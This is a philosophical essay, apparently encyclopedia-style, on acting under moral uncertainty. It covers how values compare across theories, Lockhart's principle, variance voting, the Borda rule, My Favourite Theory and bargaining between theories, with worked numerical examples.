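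MacAskill and colleagues say that one theory is an amplified version of another if it has the same interval-scale structure but every difference in choiceworthiness is larger. Suppose failing to prevent a certain death has a wrongness of 10 on the amplified version of Ursula's new view and 1 on the other version. She has a credence of 0.2 in the new view and 0.8 in a rival theory on which preventing the death would be a mistake of size 1. On the amplified version she should prevent the death, since 0.2 × 10 is more than 0.8 × 1. On the other version she should not, since 0.2 × 1 is less than 0.8 × 1.

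If amplified theories are possible, the arbitrary unit argument fails, because there is more to a theory than its ranking of gambles. One utilitarian may think that everyone matters as much as the common view says strangers do, and another that everyone matters as much as it says one's own family does. They would always make the same choices, but the first thinks killing someone is wrong only because it reduces welfare, while the second thinks it is also wrong because it betrays a special relationship.

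### What could make a comparison true?

MacAskill and colleagues explain amplification by analogy with mass. Some philosophers think facts about mass are fundamentally relations between objects, such as one being heavier than another. Absolutists think each object has a mass of its own, and that the relations follow from it. Only absolutists can distinguish our world from one in which everything has twice the mass. MacAskill and colleagues are absolutists about choiceworthiness. They think an option has some amount of choiceworthiness, and that a comparison between two theories is true if the amount the option would have if one theory were correct differs in the right way from the amount it would have if the other were.

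This gives every theory a place on one universal scale, but it requires a substantial claim about what value is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that choiceworthiness might instead be only a convenient way to represent a theory's ranking of risky options. It also raises the question of how anyone could get evidence for one theory over another if both rank everything alike. MacAskill and colleagues concede that theories that presuppose a different account of value may remain incomparable with the rest.

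To find the rate, they advise spreading one's credence over amplified versions of each theory and using the ordinary methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases. For instance, on one version of prioritarianism, a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country matters a million times as much as it does on utilitarianism, and on another it matters about as much. They find it clear that the first version deserves far less credence.

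But giving the extreme version far less credence than the modest one may not be enough. If someone gives the extreme version a thousandth of her credence in prioritarianism and the modest version the rest, her average rate is about 1,001 to 1, and the extreme version accounts for nearly all of that. To keep it from dominating, she would have to give it less than about a millionth of that credence, and it is hard to see how intuitions about cases could support such a precise judgement.

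Sepielli once suggested using degrees of blame as the common scale. As MacAskill and colleagues read him, two wrongs on different theories are equal if the agent is equally disposed to blame people for them. They object that a mild temperament, or depression brought on by a demanding theory, might lead someone to blame people very little even if they don't think the wrongs are small.

Ross's second proposal infers how values compare across theories from what an agent ought to do. Suppose she has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that favours A and 0.9 in one that favours B, and we judge that she ought to choose A. Then the difference in value between A and B must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards. Kate has a credence of 0.2 in Singer's view that she must give away much of her money and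 0.8 in common-sense morality. We think she should give because we already believe that more is at stake if Singer is right.

Stefan Riedener accepts something like the order that they reject. On his constructivist account, comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation, under norms for forming beliefs, about what one ought to do given one's uncertainty. They do not hold independently of morally uncertain agents. This account does not need a universal scale of value. Hudson's agent can see no common measure between her theories, but on this account deliberation could supply one. However, people who begin with different beliefs may arrive at different exchange rates between theories.

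### The pairs that remain

There is still no agreed way to compare units of value between utilitarianism and absolutist deontology. Tarsney says he has no general solution for such pairs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about utilitarian and Kantian theories. The content that two such theories share may even support opposite answers. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which gives saving the ten a value of 10 and the lie a value of −0.01. He has 1% credence in a theory that values saving lives but forbids lying whatever the consequences.

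If saving a life has the same value under absolutism and utilitarianism, the lie is infinitely bad under absolutism, and even a tiny credence in absolutism is enough to rule out lying. If the lie is equally bad under both theories, saving a life has only infinitesimal value under absolutism, and Doug should lie unless he is about a thousand times as confident in absolutism as in utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural to match the theories on the value of a life, but they aren't sure, and would have Doug split his credence between the two ways of matching them.

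People do have some intuitions about how value compares across very different theories. Tarsney imagines an agent, equally confident in utilitarianism and Kantianism, who could push an innocent person in front of a trolley to save one other person and prevent $1,000 of damage to a car. The killing seems clearly more wrong on the Kantian view than preventing the damage is good on the utilitarian one. This intuition rules out some extreme exchange rates between the two theories, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do if the killing would save five people.

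## If units cannot be compared, must the agent give up hedging?

Suppose Hudson is right that nothing fixes an exchange rate between two theories' units of value. He concluded that "hedging will be quite impossible for the ethically uncertain agent". MacAskill and colleagues quote this conclusion and reply that he overlooked the possibility that an agent might use one rule when she can compare her theories and another when she can't.

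### Choices that need no exchange rate

The agent can still prefer an option that dominates another, meaning that at least one theory she finds credible ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. The vegetables dominated the meat in this way for the diner who enjoyed both dishes equally.

Dominance rarely applies to real choices. Some people argue that the rich should give much of their income to the poor, because giving is certainly permissible and keeping the money may be gravely wrong. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that a typical person also has some credence that she has no moral reason to give and a good reason to spend the money on herself or her family. On that view giving is slightly worse, so it does not dominate keeping the money.

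In other conflicts, the same option is best at almost any exchange rate between the units. MacAskill and colleagues use Hudson's pair of goods, pleasure and self-realization, and imagine Rebecca, whose credence is split equally between the view that only pleasure makes a life good and the view that only self-realization does. She can choose a life of pleasure, a life of solitary study, or a middle path with one cocktail fewer than the first and one morning of contemplation fewer than the second. They think she should clearly take the middle path.

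Suppose the life of pleasure scores 100 for pleasure and 0 for self-realization, the life of study 0 and 100, and the middle path 99 and 99. The middle path is then best whenever a unit of self-realization is worth between 1/99 and 99 units of pleasure. Rebecca only needs to know that the rate falls within this range. But even that requires comparing the units, which Hudson would not grant. To hedge, an agent who fully accepts his premise needs a rule that supplies a scale from outside the theories.

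### Lockhart's principle

In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed such a rule, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each choice, the agent assigns one degree of rightness to every theory's best available option and a lower one to every theory's worst. If a theory ranks all the options equally, they all count as maximally right. She then maximizes expected value on the adjusted scales.

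In the earlier example with options A, B and C, Theory 2's numbers shrink from 0, 70 and 100 to 0, 7 and 10, and B wins. B would win whatever unit we had used for Theory 2, because the principle removes the unit.

But the rate now depends on which options are available. Suppose the agent gets a fourth option, D, which scores 0 on Theory 1 and 1,000 on Theory 2's original scale.

| Option | Score without D | Score with D |
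|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7.6 | 5.08 |
| C | 4 | 0.4 |
| D | – | 4 |

She should now switch from B to A, although D isn't worth choosing and neither theory's evaluation of A or B has changed. One unit of Theory 1 equals 10 units of Theory 2 in the smaller choice and 100 in the larger one. If these were claims about how value really compares, they would contradict each other.

Lockhart defended his principle as a kind of fair competition, like an election in which every vote counts equally however strongly voters feel. Sepielli answers that we cannot treat moral theories fairly or unfairly. He also objects that what the agent ought to do would depend on how she chose to impose a scale, and that choice seems irrelevant to what she ought to do. She could, for example, have equalized the gap between the best option and the average one.

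MacAskill and colleagues accept this as a criticism of any claim about how theories actually compare. But they think that if there is no fact about how theories compare, it makes sense to want a procedure that isn't biased towards one theory, which they call giving theories "equal say". They deny that Lockhart's principle achieves this. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act forces 10 billion people to live in agony, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which nearly all acts are either right or wrong, with little in between. If she treats the best possible acts as equally good on both theories, and the worst as equally bad, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. So she may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, and the same would be true if her credence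 in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

### Variance voting

Their own rule, variance voting, equalizes how widely each theory's values are spread, not the distance between the extremes. The variance is the average squared distance of the values from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. To normalize a theory, the agent subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation:

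normalized CW(A) = (CW(A) − mean) ÷ standard deviation

On Theory 1, the values 10, 8 and 0 have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 4.32. On Theory 2, the values 0, 70 and 100 have a mean of about 56.7 and a standard deviation of about 41.9. The table below shows the results, with the last column calculated from unrounded values.

| Option | Theory 1 (0.6) | Theory 2 (0.4) | Expected score |
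|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | −1.35 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| C | −1.39 | 1.03 | −0.42 |

B wins. Multiplying all of Theory 2's numbers by a million also multiplies its standard deviation by a million, so the table stays the same.

To justify using variance rather than another measure of spread, MacAskill and colleagues rely on two results by Owen Cotton-Barratt. First, a theory that gives every option the same value can't affect any decision, so we might measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. If we plot each theory as a point, with one axis per option, this distance corresponds to the standard deviation. The second result concerns voting power. Starting from complete uncertainty about how the agent will divide her credence, we ask how much a tiny increase in her credence in a theory would improve her decisions by that theory's own standard.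 Only normalizing by variance makes this improvement the same for every theory.

This is a better defence than Lockhart had, but variance voting also depends on which options are available. When D becomes available, A scores about 0.44 and B about 0.24, so the agent again switches to A. She could avoid this by taking the variance over all conceivable options. MacAskill and colleagues lean against that, without much confidence, partly because nobody could work out how an option compares with every conceivable alternative.

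### The Borda rule

Variance voting needs theories that measure the gaps between options, but some theories only rank them. Kant's ethics may be one. It ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it may make no sense to ask which of those gaps is larger. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues borrow the Borda rule from voting. On each theory, an option's score is the number of available options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent weights these scores by her credence in each theory and adds them up.

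In their example, Julia is a judge who is very confident that a defendant is innocent of murder. If she acquits him, a crowd will riot and several people will die. A retrial would make a riot much less likely.

| Verdict | Utilitarian (35%) | Common-sense (34%) | Deontological (31%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | 2 | −2 | −2 | −0.60 |
| Retrial | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Acquit | −2 | 0 | 2 | −0.08 |

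Julia should call a retrial. She is certain that this is at least the second-best option. If she followed her most probable theory, she would convict an innocent man.

A retrial also beats each of the other verdicts in a head-to-head contest, and many voting theorists prefer methods that always elect such a winner. MacAskill and colleagues reject those methods because an agent using them who becomes more confident in a theory may end up with an option that is worse according to that theory.

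Under the Borda rule, counting one option as two can change the verdict. Sophie can let a runaway train kill five people, flick a switch so that it kills one, or push a large man in front of it. With 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories, flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 0.5 to 0.4. But if the switch can go left or right with the same effect, and she counts these as two options, doing nothing scores 0.6 and each switch option scores 0.5. Variance voting has a similar problem. MacAskill and colleagues solve it by giving every option a size, so that splitting an option splits its size too. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, calls this an ad hoc addition and argues that adding a genuinely separate option that duplicates an existing one could still change the verdict.

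The Borda rule also discards information about the size of the gaps between options when theories provide it. In the example, it gives A, B and C scores of 0.4, 0 and −0.4. It favours A because it does not account for B being nearly as good as A on Theory 1 and much better on Theory 2.

### Do these rules answer Hudson?

If Hudson meant that an agent with incomparable theories can't take account of her uncertainty at all, he was wrong. Julia's choice of a retrial, for example, depends on all her credences and on each theory's full ranking of the options. Variance voting also lets an agent take account of how large a loss is relative to the other differences within the same theory.

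But the meat-eater from before, with a credence of 0.8 in a permissive theory and 0.2 in a strict one, has only two dishes to choose from. Each theory therefore has one better option and one worse one, and all three rules make the gap between them the same size. Under these rules, her choice always follows the more probable theory, so she should order the meat whether the wrong on the strict theory is 50 units or 50 million. Cases like hers made hedging attractive in the first place. The rules replace the comparison that Hudson says is missing with a convention, which can't capture whether one theory has more at stake than another. A defender of the rules can fairly reply that if Hudson's premise is true, there is no fact about which theory has more at stake.

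### My Favourite Theory

If we cannot show that the stakes are higher on one theory than on another, perhaps the agent should follow the theory she finds most probable. This view, called My Favourite Theory, needs no exchange rate or normalization, and it fits the behaviour of the many people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version of My Favourite Theory, the view that an agent should follow the moral theory she finds most probable. A simple version allows someone split evenly between a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Their version rules this out because, when theories are tied, the agent may not follow one that she has violated more recently than the others. When the favourite theory permits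 every option, the agent turns to the next most probable theory, which prevents violations of dominance.

A harder problem is how to count theories. Suppose someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival. If she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and gives each 30%, the rival becomes her favourite. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. Under My Favourite Theory, she must do what utilitarianism recommends even though all 98 versions condemn it. Gustafsson answers that if we find this absurd because the 98 versions belong together, we must have a principled way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory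 could use that instead.

Critics also object that My Favourite Theory ignores stakes. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in theory X and 0.4 in theory Y. Going up is worth 5 on X and 1 on Y, while going down is worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up, although she risks losing 3 units to gain 1. Gustafsson points out that this objection assumes the units of X and Y are comparable, since otherwise nobody can say that more is at stake on Y.

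### A plan that is worse on every theory

He has nevertheless given up the view, because of a case in which the agent chooses after learning something new. She starts with credence 0.5 in each theory and knows that a newly published argument will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. If her credence in X rises, she will face the choice just described. If her credence in Y rises, she will face its mirror image, in which going up is worth 1 on X and 5 on Y and going down is still worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up either way.

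If X is true, she has a 0.6 chance of hearing the argument for X and getting 5, and a 0.4 chance of hearing the argument for Y and getting 1, which averages 3.4. If she had planned to go down in both cases, she would have got 4. The figures are the same if Y is true, so she follows a plan she knows is worse in expectation whichever theory is correct. Each comparison is within a single theory, so a sceptic about exchange rates can't dismiss it.

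Gustafsson shows that the Borda rule, Lockhart's kind of normalization and variance voting fail in the same way when the agent applies them to the options available at each choice. He thinks any approach without exchange rates will have trouble here, because it can decide between two options only by which theory is more probable. The agent could choose the better plan at the start and stick to it, but she would then have to ignore moral evidence she received later. MacAskill and colleagues argue that whether an agent should look ahead and choose among sequences of acts is a separate question from how she should weigh theories. This argument seems hasty, since their rule leads her to the worse plan.

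An agent who maximizes expected value at a fixed exchange rate avoids the problem, even if the rate is arbitrary. Suppose she counts a unit of Y as worth a tenth of a unit of X. She then goes up if the argument favours X and down if it favours Y. This plan is worth 4.6 if X is true and 2.8 if Y is true. It is lopsided, but no other plan is better on both theories. Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected value may still be the best approach, even if its verdicts are arbitrary. He also mentions the possibility that rationality requires moral certainty, but that would not help an agent who is uncertain.

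### Doing without theories

Carr proposes that an agent should spread her credence over the possible values of her options instead of over theories. This suits the many people who worry about eating fish without having any theory in mind. But those values still need a common unit, as the cases of Inti and Extani showed.

Aboodi asks how an agent could justify assuming a comparison between theories. He thinks someone like Inti can, provided that her conflicting intuitions count as evidence. Justifying it is much harder when her doubt comes from trusting experts or from disagreement with people she respects, because she has no access to whatever would make their units match. Aboodi also suspects that Carr's method works only where the agent could have justified a comparison anyway. If so, the method doesn't help her where Hudson's premise holds.

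### Bargaining between theories

Many donors respond to moral doubt by dividing their money. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant imagine Jane, who is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split her fortune in proportion to her credence in each theory, and note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy does something similar with billions of dollars.

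A proportional split doesn't help an agent decide whether to push a man in front of a trolley, and in other cases it can be disastrous. In one example, ten giraffes are in one flooding mine shaft and 20 canaries are in another. The agent has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which all the animals count equally, and a view of Shelly Kagan's, on which we assume a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

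| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If she divides her effort between the shafts, all the animals die. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore suggest that she imagine a representative for each theory and ask what the two representatives would agree to. Neither would agree to her dividing her effort.

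Some bargaining rules need no common unit. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If all the animals die without a deal, saving the giraffes scores 10 × 10 = 100, saving the canaries 20 × 5 = 100, and blocking neither shaft 16 × 8 = 128. Multiplying one view's numbers by ten multiplies every product by ten, so blocking neither shaft still has the largest product.

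It is hard to say what happens if the representatives fail to agree. If the fallback were to save the giraffes, Kagan's representative would already have the best possible outcome and refuse every other option. An imaginary negotiation has no natural fallback, so the agent must choose one, and her choice can determine the result just as an exchange rate would.
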